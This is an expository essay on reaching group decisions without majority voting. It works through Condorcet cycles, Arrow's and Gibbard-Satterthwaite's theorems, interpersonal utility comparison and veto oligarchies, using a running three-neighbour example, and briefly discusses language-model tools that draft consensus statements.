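# Reaching a collective view without majority voting: social choice limits, deliberation and AI synthesis

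## What it means to reach a group view without a vote

Collective choice is how a group whose members want different things reaches one decision or shared position. Majority voting is the best-known method, but many groups use others. In their meetings, Quakers look for a decision that everyone present can accept. Diplomats revise a text until no state objects, and researchers have recently built software that drafts statements for a divided group to endorse. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual inputs become group results, applies to many of these methods, including some without ballots.

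### Three neighbours and a majority cycle

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe jointly own a vacant plot. They can plant a garden on it, build a workshop or lay a car park, and they rank the options like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | garden | workshop | car park |
| Ben | workshop | car park | garden |
| Chloe | car park | garden | workshop |

The neighbours compare the options two at a time. Ana and Chloe prefer the garden to the workshop, so the garden wins 2–1. Ana and Ben prefer the workshop to the car park, so the workshop wins 2–1. But Ben and Chloe prefer the car park to the garden, so the car park wins 2–1. The group has a majority cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no option beats all the others. This happens even though each neighbour's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published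 this paradox in 1785, and it is still called Condorcet's paradox. The rankings here follow the pattern in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014).

The three could hold two votes in a row and accept the winner of the second, but then whoever sets the order of the votes determines the result. If they first vote between the garden and the workshop, and then between the winner and the car park, they get a car park. If they start with the workshop against the car park, they get a garden, and if they start with the car park against the garden, they get a workshop.

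Larger groups can produce the same kind of cycle. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, by the philosopher Christian List (2017), gives an example in which a third of the voters hold each ranking, so each majority in the cycle contains two thirds of the voters. Three people can rank three options without ties in 216 ways, and 12 of these, or about 6 percent, produce a cycle. If every ranking is equally likely, the chance grows with more voters and more options, but List points out that this assumption is the one most favourable to cycles. In a large electorate, a slight lean towards some rankings can push the chance towards zero, and several studies suggest that cycles are rare in practice. Condorcet's paradox is therefore a poor guide to what will happen at the next election, but it proves that there may be no option that "the majority wants".

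### Preferences, profiles and rules

In this theory, a preference is a ranking. Ana ranks the garden above the workshop, but her ranking doesn't show how strongly she prefers it. Kenneth Arrow, the American economist whose impossibility theorem shaped the modern field, deliberately left out strength of preference because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people. A preference profile lists every group member's ranking. The table above is the neighbours' profile.

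An aggregation rule is any fixed procedure, with or without ballots, that turns the members' inputs into one group result. Majority rule and dictatorship are both examples; under dictatorship, the result always follows the same person's input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* shows how to count the possible rules. If three people each choose one of two options, there are eight possible combinations of choices. For each combination, a rule can return one option, the other, or a tie. That makes 3⁸, or 6,561, possible rules, most of which are absurd.

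Majority rule has a strong claim to be the right rule when there are only two options, and the neighbours' difficulty begins when there is a third. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, it is the only rule that accepts every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, never hurts an option for gaining a vote, and lets one changed vote break a tie.

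Many people who dislike majority votes are concerned about the losing side. Cycles are another reason to look for an alternative, but probably not the usual one. In a guide for Model UN conferences, where students act as diplomats, the UN says that a majority has no need to understand the minority who disagree. It also has a practical concern, because General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations and states that did not vote for one are less likely to carry it out. The Assembly now adopts roughly 80 percent of its resolutions without a vote.

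Critics also object to what a vote counts. Voters can choose only among the options on the ballot. In *The Market and the Forum*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1986) notes that social choice theory normally takes both the options and people's preferences as given, and assumes that the political process does not change those preferences. He doubts that such preferences deserve so much trust. People may misreport what they want in order to get a better result, or they may have limited their wishes to what seems attainable. They may also know little about the question. List reports that when organisers give randomly chosen citizens balanced briefing papers and a weekend of discussion, the participants tend to become better informed and often change their opinions.

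### Words for agreement

Groups that decide against majority voting usually say they want agreement, which can mean several things. The most demanding is unanimity, where every member favours the same outcome. Under a unanimity rule, the group changes course only if every member agrees.

Consensus is a weaker requirement. It is an outcome to which no member maintains an objection, even if it is not everyone's first choice. In the UN's usage, states reach consensus when they adopt a text without a vote, and a state may let a text through while putting its reservations on record. If 192 members accept the text and one asks for a vote, there is no consensus. Standards bodies use a looser test. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, gives the definition from a guide by the standards organisations ISO and IEC, which rules out lasting resistance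 on matters of substance from any "important part of the concerned interests". Someone has to judge which objectors are important, so a group can declare consensus over the protests of the rest.

A compromise is a settlement in which each side gives up part of what it wanted. The term describes what a deal contains, while consensus describes the members' attitude to it, so a compromise may win everyone's assent or pass by one vote. Mary Parker Follett (1925), in *Constructive Conflict*, a lecture to business managers, thought compromises unstable because people who have given up part of what they want will eventually try to get all of it.

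Common ground is a statement endorsed by people who otherwise disagree on the issue. Meta-consensus is agreement on what the issue is about and which considerations count, without agreement on the answer. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) describes a case of both, a dialogue on HIV-AIDS policy in Colorado among 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. One side saw AIDS as a matter of public health and the other as a matter of morals, and each rejected the other's framing. After months of meetings with a mediator, they signed an agreement which included the statement that prevention methods should suit the range of moral perspectives in a community. That statement was common ground because both sides endorsed it. They also reached a meta-consensus, because in endorsing it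 each side accepted that the other's values had a legitimate place in the policy.

The concrete measures in the same agreement were a grudging consensus. They included moral education in schools, which the activists still disliked, and sexually explicit material aimed at gay men, which the Christians still disliked. Neither side had persuaded the other. When a discussion after the signing turned to whether being gay is a lifestyle choice, it nearly became a heated argument, and the mediator suggested that everybody go home.

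### What "without voting" can mean

When people say that a group settled something without voting, they may be describing quite different events.

Discussion may have changed what the members want. Suppose Ben learns that paving the plot would send rainwater into his cellar, and he moves the car park from second place to last. Now the garden beats the workshop 2–1, with the votes of Ana and Chloe, and beats the car park 2–1, with the votes of Ana and Ben. This removes the cycle, but the three still have different favourites and need some way of getting from their rankings to the garden. Elster describes a more ambitious hope, which he associates with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that reasoned public debate would bring everybody to the same preferences and leave nothing to aggregate. List considers this unrealistic as a general model. Very few organisations decide by pure consensus,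 and in most real cases people first talk and then vote.

A group may also keep the rankings unchanged and combine them by a rule other than majority. If the neighbours give two points to a first place and one to a second, each option gets three points and they tie. Under a unanimity rule, the plot stays vacant until all three accept the same plan, and each neighbour can hold out for a favourite. Counting points is still voting in the ordinary sense, but an onlooker might say that the neighbours under the unanimity rule never voted. Even so, both procedures start from the same set of rankings and produce a result.

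Someone may also propose a new option that gives both sides what they want. In Follett's example, she and another reader were in a small room in the Harvard library. He wanted the window open and she wanted it shut, so they opened a window in the empty room next door. He had only wanted more air, and she had only wanted to avoid the north wind, so neither gave anything up. Follett called this integration and distinguished it from compromise.

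A new option can help even when it is nobody's favourite. Suppose a friend draws up a plan for the plot with flower beds, a shed and one parking space, and each neighbour ranks it second. Ben and Chloe prefer the mixed plan to the garden, Ana and Chloe prefer it to the workshop, and Ana and Ben prefer it to the car park. It beats each of the original options 2–1, although the cycle among those three remains.

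Until recently, finding such an option took a resourceful member or a good mediator. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. By repeating that prediction, it can write new text on request, including a draft statement for a group or a guess at how a person with certain opinions would react to one. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) observe in *Generative Social Choice* that voting theory has traditionally dealt with a few predetermined options, and they use language models to extend it to open-ended questions answered in writing. In later work under the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), the options are all possible statements, which are too many to list on a ballot.

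### Rules without ballots

A group that stops voting can still face the paradoxes of social choice, because the theory doesn't depend on ballots. Arrow asked what a group can derive from its members' preferences, however those preferences are learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that an aggregation rule is a mapping from inputs to results, not a set of instructions that people follow.

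Suppose a fourth neighbour, Dana, talks to each of the three owners and then announces how the group ranks the plans, without holding a vote. If she would always announce the same ranking after hearing the same three preferences, she is using an aggregation rule, which could be written out as a table with 216 rows. Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more options, no rule for ranking them can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, and it applies to Dana's rule as fully as it does to an election. If she instead announced different rankings on different days after hearing the same preferences, a theorem about fixed rules would not apply to her. But this would be little help to the owners, because the outcome would depend on something other than what they want.

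Changing people's minds and writing new options work differently, because they alter the profile or the menu before any rule is applied. They can turn a hard profile into an easy one, as happened with Ben's cellar. Unless they produce unanimity, however, someone or something must still turn several rankings into one result. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes an AI system by Tessler and colleagues that drafts consensus statements by alternating participants' critiques with votes on complete drafts. A method may therefore avoid voting or only move it to a step where members no longer notice it.

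In international diplomacy, outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a decision made without a vote reflects agreement or pressure from the majority. According to InforMEA, an information portal on environmental treaties, the presiding officer judges whether a meeting has reached consensus from the views delegates express and a subjective sense of the room. If nobody formally objects, the decision is final. But delegates know how a vote would go. A delegation that pushes a minority view too far risks provoking one, according to the UN's *Action Phase*, a guide to how resolutions pass. It would then lose the vote and any concessions it had already won in the text. Where the rules forbid voting, that threat disappears and every delegation holds a veto, which it can use to extract concessions from the states that most want a decision.

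## What Arrow's theorem rules out, with or without ballots

Condorcet and his successors studied voting methods one at a time and found faults in each. Kenneth Arrow instead listed some properties that an acceptable aggregation rule should have and asked which rules have all of them. His answer therefore also covers rules that nobody has invented yet.

### The theorem and its conditions

Take a fixed set of at least three options and a fixed, finite group of people who each rank them. Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn such a preference profile into a ranking for the group. In its modern form, it states that a rule is a dictatorship if it meets these four conditions:

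- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking. It compares every pair of options, possibly as a tie, and if it places A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it places A at least as high as C.
- Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each member ranks A and B.

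A member is a dictator if the group's ranking always follows their strict preferences. Arrow required, as a fifth condition, that there be no dictator, so the theorem equivalently states that no rule meets all five conditions.

The reason for the domain condition is that groups usually choose their procedures before they know what their members will want. If Ana, Ben and Chloe can rank any of their three plans as tied, each has 13 possible rankings, and the rule must handle 2,197 profiles. This is sometimes more than a group needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a rule for selfish people dividing a pie need not handle profiles in which somebody wants a smaller slice.

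Majority rule fails the ordering condition because it produces a cycle when applied to the neighbours' profile. The economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow had no reason to expect a group to have the consistent preferences of a rational person. Arrow replied that a transitive ranking makes the final choice independent of the path that leads to it. The neighbours had no such ranking, so the order of their votes decided whether they got a garden, a workshop or a car park.

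The Pareto condition requires the group to rank the garden above the car park if all three neighbours do. Arrow thought that people could reject this condition only if they held "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". But the political scientist Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, imagines a herding people who all come to believe that slaughtering their cattle will bring paradise on earth. He suggests that a good rule might filter out that belief.

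Independence is the hardest condition to understand and the one critics dispute most. Suppose the neighbours add a fourth option, selling the plot, and use the Borda count, which gives four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for fourth. Ana ranks the garden first, the workshop second, the car park third and the sale last. Ben and Chloe both rank the workshop first and the garden second. The workshop wins with 11 points to the garden's 10. If Ana then moves the workshop to last place, it falls to 9 points and the garden wins. The Borda count violates independence because the winner changed from the workshop to the garden even though all three neighbours still rank those two options in the same order as before.

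Arrow defended the independence condition partly by arguing that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. Mackie replies that the condition also excludes preferences about available ones. In the American presidential election of 2000, it seems right that the ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, but less obvious that it should not depend on what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Mackie also cites an experiment by Todd Davies and colleagues, who showed people various preference profiles and asked which option the group should choose. Almost all participants gave answers that violated independence.

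The economist Marc Fleurbaey also objects to independence on grounds of fairness. Finding out whether Ann and Bob envy each other's shares of some fruit requires asking how each would feel if they swapped. Independence forbids using their answers to rank the actual division against another one.

The word "dictator" can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Zelig, who has no opinions of his own and adopts those of whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three that decides by majority, Zelig always wins, so he counts as a dictator although he leads nobody. With an unrestricted domain, however, a dictator must prevail even when everybody else wants the opposite, so copying others can't explain why he always wins.

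### How the conditions produce a dictator

The proof uses decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive for A over B if the group ranks A above B whenever every member of the coalition does, whatever the others think. The Pareto condition makes the three neighbours together decisive for every pair. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (Miku, 2022) gives a short proof in two steps, following the economist Amartya Sen. First, a coalition that is decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. Second, any decisive coalition of two or more people contains a smaller decisive coalition.

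To see why decisiveness spreads, suppose that Ana and Ben are decisive for the garden over the workshop. Take a profile in which both of them rank the garden first, the workshop second and the car park third. Chloe prefers the workshop to the car park and may put the garden anywhere. The group must then rank

1. the garden above the workshop, because Ana and Ben are decisive for that pair;
2. the workshop above the car park, because all three prefer it;
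3. the garden above the car park, because the ranking is transitive.

Chloe could have ranked the garden above or below the car park without changing this result. By independence, the group's ranking of the garden and the car park can depend only on how the members rank those two. So whenever Ana and Ben both rank the garden above the car park, the group does too, which makes them decisive for the garden over the car park. Repeating the argument with the options in other positions shows that they are decisive for every pair. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) calls this step the contagion lemma.

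The next step is to shrink the coalition, starting with all three neighbours. If Ana alone is decisive for the garden over the car park, contagion makes her decisive for everything, and the group has a dictator. If she is not, there is some profile in which she prefers the garden to the car park but the group does not rank it higher.

Starting from that profile, we change only where each person ranks the workshop. Everyone now places it below the garden, and Ben and Chloe also place it below the car park. Ana may place it above or below the car park. Nobody has changed their ranking of the garden and the car park, so by independence the group still ranks the car park at least as high as the garden. Everyone ranks the garden above the workshop, so the group does too. The group must therefore rank the car park above the workshop. Ben and Chloe share this ranking, and the group adopts it whether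 or not Ana agrees, so the two of them are decisive for the car park over the workshop. By contagion, they are decisive for every pair.

The same argument separates Ben from Chloe. If Ben alone is not decisive for the garden over the car park, there is a profile in which he prefers the garden but the group ranks the car park at least as high. Suppose the workshop is moved again, so that Ben and Chloe both place it below the garden and Chloe also places it below the car park. The group then ranks the garden above the workshop, because Ben and Chloe are jointly decisive. It still ranks the car park at least as high as the garden, so it ranks the car park above the workshop. Only Chloe had to prefer the car park to the workshop, which makes her the dictator. In a larger group, the splitting continues until one person is left.

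Mackie gives a rougher explanation of what each condition contributes. The unrestricted domain eliminates rules that compare options in pairs, such as majority rule, because some profiles produce cycles. Independence eliminates rules that use an option's position in the whole ranking, such as the Borda count, leaving dictatorship.

### Facilitators and language models

This proof uses only the rankings that go in and the group ranking that comes out, so it doesn't require anyone to cast or count votes. It applies to Dana, the neighbour who announces a ranking for the owners, as long as she follows a fixed rule. It also applies to a language model that receives the three rankings and always returns the same answer to the same input.

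If Dana or the model never overrides a unanimous preference, has no dictator, and produces a proper ranking for every profile, then independence must fail. This means there are two profiles in which each owner's ranking of some pair, say the garden and the car park, is the same, but the group's ranking of that pair differs. If Ben asks why the car park has dropped below the garden, the explanation will have to mention what somebody thinks of the workshop. List describes this as a loss of transparency. Giving up a different condition also causes problems. A facilitator who can handle only some profiles will fail when opinions are more diverse than expected, and one who overrides unanimous preferences will have trouble explaining whom the result serves.

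A single meeting will rarely reveal the problem, because the theorem concerns what a rule does across all possible combinations of individual preferences. Consulting only some of the people does not help either. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) adapts the contagion argument to mechanisms that use only a sample of a population's preferences, and proves another impossibility theorem.

People tell facilitators and language models more than a ranking. They give reasons, describe their fears and say how much they care. Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to a rule that uses this information. But if such a rule gives different results for two groups with identical rankings, something else they said made the difference, and the members may reasonably want to know what it was.

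### What lies outside the theorem

A rule can escape the theorem if some combinations of rankings never arise. If two of the three neighbours always share the same ranking, majority rule returns that ranking and no cycle can occur. Majority cycles also cannot occur when an odd number of voters have preferences that fit a single line of options, such as temperatures from cold to hot. But some restrictions do not help. When selfish people divide a sum of money by majority rule, a new majority can nearly always form around a different division. Mackie notes that some legislatures still settle such questions stably by giving everyone a share, perhaps because members care about fairness.

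Members can also supply more than rankings, for example by grading each plan. Suppose they do so as follows:

| | Garden | Workshop | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | excellent | good | poor |
| Ben | poor | excellent | acceptable |
| Chloe | acceptable | poor | good |
| Median grade | acceptable | good | acceptable |

These grades imply the same rankings that produced the majority cycle, but the workshop comes first because it has the highest middle (median) grade. Changing the car park's grades cannot alter how the other two plans compare. Median grading satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not include this possibility. Median grading works only if the members mean roughly the same thing by "good". If each member might use any standard, the grades contain no more usable information than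 the rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

The owners need only one plan for their plot, so they might give up on a full ranking and just choose a winner. But Arrow's ordering condition has a weaker counterpart for choices. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) describes a result by Sen about choices based on comparing options in pairs, where the chosen options are those that no other available option beats. This requires less than a ranking because the comparisons need not be transitive. With a finite number of options, choices have this form exactly when they meet two consistency requirements. The first is that an option chosen from a large set must still be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. If the neighbours choose the garden from the three plans and the workshop then becomes impossible,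 they should still choose the garden. Yet Ben and Chloe both prefer the car park to the garden, and would win a vote between the two. The second requirement is that an option chosen from each of two sets must also be chosen from the two sets combined. It seems more harmless, but the 2022 paper shows that it also significantly limits voting rules. If a group drops such requirements, its choice may change when an unsuccessful option disappears.

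The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use chance. If the neighbours draw a name from a hat and adopt that person's ranking, one person decides the outcome each time, but nobody is a dictator in Arrow's sense because the draw could have picked someone else.

Arrow's theorem also doesn't cover the creation of new options, because it takes the options as fixed and Arrow gave no account of where they come from. The friend's mixed plan solved the neighbours' difficulty. But a new list of options means a new profile, and if any profile is possible, the theorem applies again.

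### Misstating what one wants

Another impossibility theorem applies to choosing one winner. The philosopher Allan Gibbard published it in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published it separately in 1975. Suppose a rule chooses exactly one option for every possible profile of members' reported rankings, and at least three options can each win under some profile. If no member can ever get a result they prefer by reporting a false ranking, the rule is a dictatorship. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) proves this using decisive groups, much as Sen's proof of Arrow's theorem does.

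In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, an earlier version of his paper, Mackie (2006) gives an example that fits the three neighbours exactly. Suppose they vote first between the garden and the workshop, and then between the winner and the car park. If everyone votes honestly, the car park wins, which is Ana's last choice. But if Ana votes in the first round for the workshop, her second choice, instead of the garden, her favourite, the workshop wins that round and then beats the car park with her vote and Ben's.

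Participants can still gain by misrepresenting their preferences when a conversation replaces the ballots. Suppose Dana weighs the four options, including the sale, in the same way as the Borda count. If Ana tells her that the workshop would be the worst outcome, Dana will recommend the garden instead of the workshop. Gibbard's version of the theorem applies to any fixed procedure without chance in which the outcome depends on what the participants do, which can include speaking or keeping silent. If at least three outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator, some participant, with some set of preferences, has no course of action that is best whatever the others do, and so has a reason to guess what the others will say before deciding what to say.

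The theorem doesn't show how often people misstate their views. To gain by misstating hers, Ana needs a fair idea of what the others want, and they may notice and misstate their own views in response. In a discussion, unlike in a secret ballot, they can also question her. When critics complained that his method invited manipulation, Borda is said to have answered that he intended it for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who had proposed the same method centuries earlier, recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth.

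Mackie adds that strategic voting is not always deceptive. In the US congressional debates over the Powell amendment and the Wilmot Proviso, members openly said that their votes were strategic.

### Comparing how much people care

Perhaps the most natural response to the neighbours' cycle is to ask who cares most. Suppose each neighbour gives 10 to their favourite plan, 0 to their least favourite, and something in between to the other:

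| | Garden | Workshop | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Chloe | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 13 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the totals put the workshop first, the garden second and the car park third. Totals can never form a cycle, and the comparison between the garden and the workshop does not depend on anyone's number for the car park.

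The numbers, which economists call utilities, can have a precise meaning for each person. Ana's 6 could mean that she would be equally happy with the workshop for certain or with a gamble that offers a 60 percent chance of the garden and a 40 percent chance of the car park. But we still can't tell whether her 10 represents as much satisfaction as Chloe's. If we double all of Chloe's numbers, they describe her attitude to every such gamble just as well. The totals then become 18 for the garden, 16 for the workshop and 23 for the car park, so the car park wins.

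Sen proved in 1970 that using numbers to measure how strongly people prefer each option does not avoid an impossibility result unless those numbers can be compared between people. If they can, several rules become available. One adds up everybody's gains and losses, as utilitarians recommend. Another, based on the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, ranks options first by how well the worst-off person fares.

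In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up members' utilities. He assumed that the preferences of each member and of the group about gambles obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. This is because the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities, and for the group and every member alike, the utility of a mixture of two gambles is the probability-weighted average of their utilities. If the group must also prefer one gamble to another whenever some members do and no member prefers the other, every weight can be positive.

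Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling Chloe's weight has the same effect as doubling her numbers, so "everyone should count equally" has no clear meaning until somebody decides how to compare her scale with Ana's. Arrow considered such comparisons meaningless.

Refusing to make any comparison also has a drawback. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's award notes that it prevented social choice theorists from saying anything worthwhile about inequality. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difficulty with Peter and Paul. Whether Peter is rich and Paul is poor or the reverse, Paul favours a transfer from Peter to himself and Peter opposes it. The preferences are the same in both cases, although most people would judge the cases very differently.

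People make such comparisons every day. If Ben's cellar would flood and Chloe would only have to park further away, few neighbours would call the two losses incomparable. Mackie points out that even bees seem to make such comparisons. Scouts returning to a swarm dance longer and more energetically for a better nest site, and the swarm gradually abandons sites with weaker support. But the bees all need the same home, so a scout has little to gain by exaggerating.

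Ana can gain by lowering her number for the workshop in the table of utilities from 6 to 3. The workshop's total then falls to 13, and her favourite, the garden, wins with 14. Limiting everyone to the same scale from 0 to 10 stops Chloe from doubling her numbers, but it does not stop this. The others cannot check Ana's 3 against anything except what she says and does. In a discussion, she might get the same effect by sounding distressed. A facilitator who gives weight to strong feelings therefore needs some reason to think they are genuine, such as members having to give something up to express them.

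### Is there a popular will?

The American political scientist William Riker drew a much larger conclusion from these theorems in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), arguing that no meaningful will of the people exists for voting to discover. Majorities can cycle, so whoever controls the agenda may control the result. Voters can misrepresent what they want, and different voting rules can choose different winners from the same preferences. Riker therefore thought that nobody can infer what voters really wanted from an election result, and that elections can only give people a chance to remove their rulers.

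Mackie gives an example in which two voting rules disagree. Among 100 voters, 51 rank A first, B second and C third, 35 rank B first, C second and A third, and 14 rank C first, B second and A third. A wins every majority comparison, but 49 voters rank it last. The Borda count chooses B, which everybody ranks first or second. Both rules seem fair, and Riker would ask which of them expresses what the people want.

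According to Mackie, this view became nearly orthodox in American political science and helped turn democratic theorists away from voting and towards discussion. But if Riker's argument is sound, it applies to discussion too. The political theorist David van Mill argued in 1996 that the collective outcomes deliberative democrats hope for are open to the same charge of arbitrariness. In Mackie's example, a facilitator who prefers A and another who prefers B could each defend their own summary of the group's view.

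Mackie's main reply is empirical. Studies of real citizens' preferences find that cycles are absent or trivial, and he argues that nobody has demonstrated one in an actual legislature, despite scholars' claims to have found them. He adds that the common voting rules give different results in invented examples but tend to agree on real preferences. In his view, people need a rule that works in the world they are likely to live in, whereas Arrow's unrestricted domain condition requires one that works in every possible world.

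He also cites several laboratory experiments in which researchers assigned each participant a favourite point in a space of policies and paid them more the closer the majority's decision came to it. The decisions fell near the centre, although theory had predicted that they could end up almost anywhere. William Bianco and colleagues later reanalysed these experiments using a theory of what majorities will do when voters think ahead, and it correctly predicted 93 percent of the outcomes. In some experiments, however, the theory allowed quite a large region of outcomes, which made its prediction easier to satisfy.

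A cycle also does not make every option equally good. In another of Mackie's examples, 99 voters produce a cycle among X, Y and Z. X beats Y and Y beats Z by only 50 votes to 49, while 98 of the 99 voters prefer Z to X. It would be odd to claim that this group has no view on Z versus X.

These replies considerably weaken Riker's claim about elections, but they are less reassuring for a committee, a jury or three neighbours. The evidence that cycles are rare comes mostly from large electorates, where even a slight shared tendency makes them unlikely. Many groups that try to decide without voting are small, and some are dividing money or land, where theory gives more reason to expect instability.

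The political theorist John Dryzek and List answer Riker differently in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003). They read the theorems as a guide to the conditions under which a group can make a meaningful decision, and argue that deliberation can help bring about those conditions. For example, manipulation becomes less of a threat if discussion encourages people to be truthful, and cycles become less likely if it makes their preferences more alike in structure. After the economist Jonathan Aldred criticised their use of two of Arrow's conditions, they acknowledged in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2004) that what they had written about independence was somewhat ambiguous.

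Mackie accepts nearly all of their argument but doubts that it is needed, since he thinks cycles are rare even among people who have not deliberated. He values discussion mainly because people give each other reasons for decisions that will bind them all. He also denies that discussion can replace a decision rule. Discussion has no natural end, and theorists who imagine it ending in consensus are relying on an unstated rule that nothing is settled until everybody agrees.

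## Unanimity, vetoes and lotteries as substitutes for majority rule

If a group relaxes only part of Arrow's ordering condition and treats its members equally, it ends up with a rule very close to unanimity.

### How a weaker ordering condition creates vetoes

Arrow's ordering condition covers ties as well as strict preferences. If the neighbours rank the garden level with the vacant plot, and the vacant plot level with the workshop, they must rank the garden level with the workshop. This requirement is demanding if a tie only means that the group could not decide. A weaker condition requires only strict preference to be transitive, so a group that ranks A above B and B above C must still rank A above C, but ties need not carry over. Sen proved in 1969 that some rules meet this weaker condition and all of Arrow's others, including the ban on dictators.

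These rules are unattractive because each gives control to some set of members, the oligarchs. The group strictly prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and never does so against the strict preference of any oligarch. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. Allan Gibbard, who showed that all such rules are oligarchic, called the arrangement a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the old Polish parliament in which a single deputy could block legislation, and judged it "vastly unsatisfactory". *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard’s Harvard Seminar Paper* (Weymark, 2014) explains that he wrote the paper for a graduate seminar taught by Arrow, Rawls and Sen in 1968–69. It appeared in print only decades later, as *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (Gibbard, 2014). Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein (1972) had by then published a closely related result in *General possibility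 theorems for group decisions*.

The proof reuses the decisive coalitions from Arrow's proof. Decisiveness still spreads from one pair of options to every other pair, because that step involved only strict preferences. The step that shrank a coalition to one person fails because it passed through a possible tie. A weaker step replaces it. If two coalitions are decisive, so is the coalition of members they share. In the neighbours' original cycle, suppose that Ana and Chloe are decisive together, and that Ana and Ben are too. Ana and Chloe prefer the garden to the workshop, and Ana and Ben prefer the workshop to the car park, so the group has both preferences. By transitivity, the group also prefers the garden to the car park, although only Ana does. By independence, and because decisiveness spreads between pairs, Ana is decisive on her own.

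Repeating this step leads to a smallest decisive coalition, and each of its members has a veto. Suppose that Ana belongs to it and prefers the garden to the workshop, but the group ranks the workshop higher. Everyone then moves the car park above the workshop, and everyone except Ana also places it above the garden. The group must rank the car park above the workshop and the workshop above the garden, so it ranks the car park above the garden, whichever of those two Ana prefers. The others are therefore decisive without her. The members they share with the smallest decisive coalition would then form a smaller decisive coalition, which is impossible.

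A rule that treats all members alike can't give vetoes to some of them only, so everybody becomes an oligarch. With a slightly stronger Pareto condition, this leaves just the Pareto-extension rule. The group ranks A above B if at least one member prefers A and nobody prefers B, and otherwise it declares a tie. Suppose the neighbours have these preferences:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
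| Ana | vacant plot | garden | workshop |
| Ben | garden | workshop | vacant plot |
| Chloe | garden | vacant plot | workshop |

All three prefer the garden to the workshop, so the group does too. The vacant plot ties with the garden because Ana disagrees with the other two, and it ties with the workshop because Ben disagrees with the other two. Ties are the normal result under this rule. If people rank the options independently and at random, three people will all agree on one pair in four on average, and ten people on one pair in 512.

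The rule favours neither side of a tie, but groups usually treat a tie as a reason to leave things alone, so the owners' decision favours whatever is already there. With the same owners and the same preferences, a vacant plot stays vacant, although Ben and Chloe want a garden, and an existing garden stays, although Ana would rather clear it.

Other ways of relaxing Arrow's conditions lead to similar vetoes. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, let the group leave pairs unranked instead of declaring ties, and again found a set of members whose disagreements leave options unranked. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) also loosens independence, so that a strict group preference may weaken to a tie when members change where they rank a third option. With four or more options, some members still hold vetoes. Blair and Pollak (1982) replaced transitivity with the weaker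 requirement that group preferences contain no cycles. They proved that if there are more options than people, someone must still be able to veto a certain number of pairwise decisions. As the number of options grows, the share of pairwise decisions that person can veto approaches 100%.

Requiring nearly everyone's support doesn't prevent cycles either. Suppose four people rank four options ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Three prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, three prefer C to D, and three prefer D to A. The same pattern works for any number of people if there are as many options as people, so a rule that needs all votes but one can still produce a cycle. According to *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025), avoiding such cycles means giving somebody a kind of veto against everyone else.

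### Procedures that work by objection

Groups that decide by consensus rarely let every preference count as a veto. They first discuss and revise the proposal, and they have customs about which objections can stop it.

At a Quaker meeting for business, a clerk introduces the matter and people speak one at a time, often with silence in between. The clerk decides how seriously to take each speaker, without counting votes, then drafts a minute recording what Quakers call the sense of the meeting and reads it aloud. Those present accept it, amend it or say that they can't accept it. If they remain divided, the meeting usually puts the matter off. *Beyond Majority Rule* (1983), a study of Quaker practice by the Jesuit Michael Sheeran, describes several degrees of dissent. A member may disagree but not wish to stand in the way, may ask the clerk to record their opposition, or may say that they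 are unable to unite with the decision. Normally only the last holds up the decision, and even then the clerk may judge that the objection carries too little weight.

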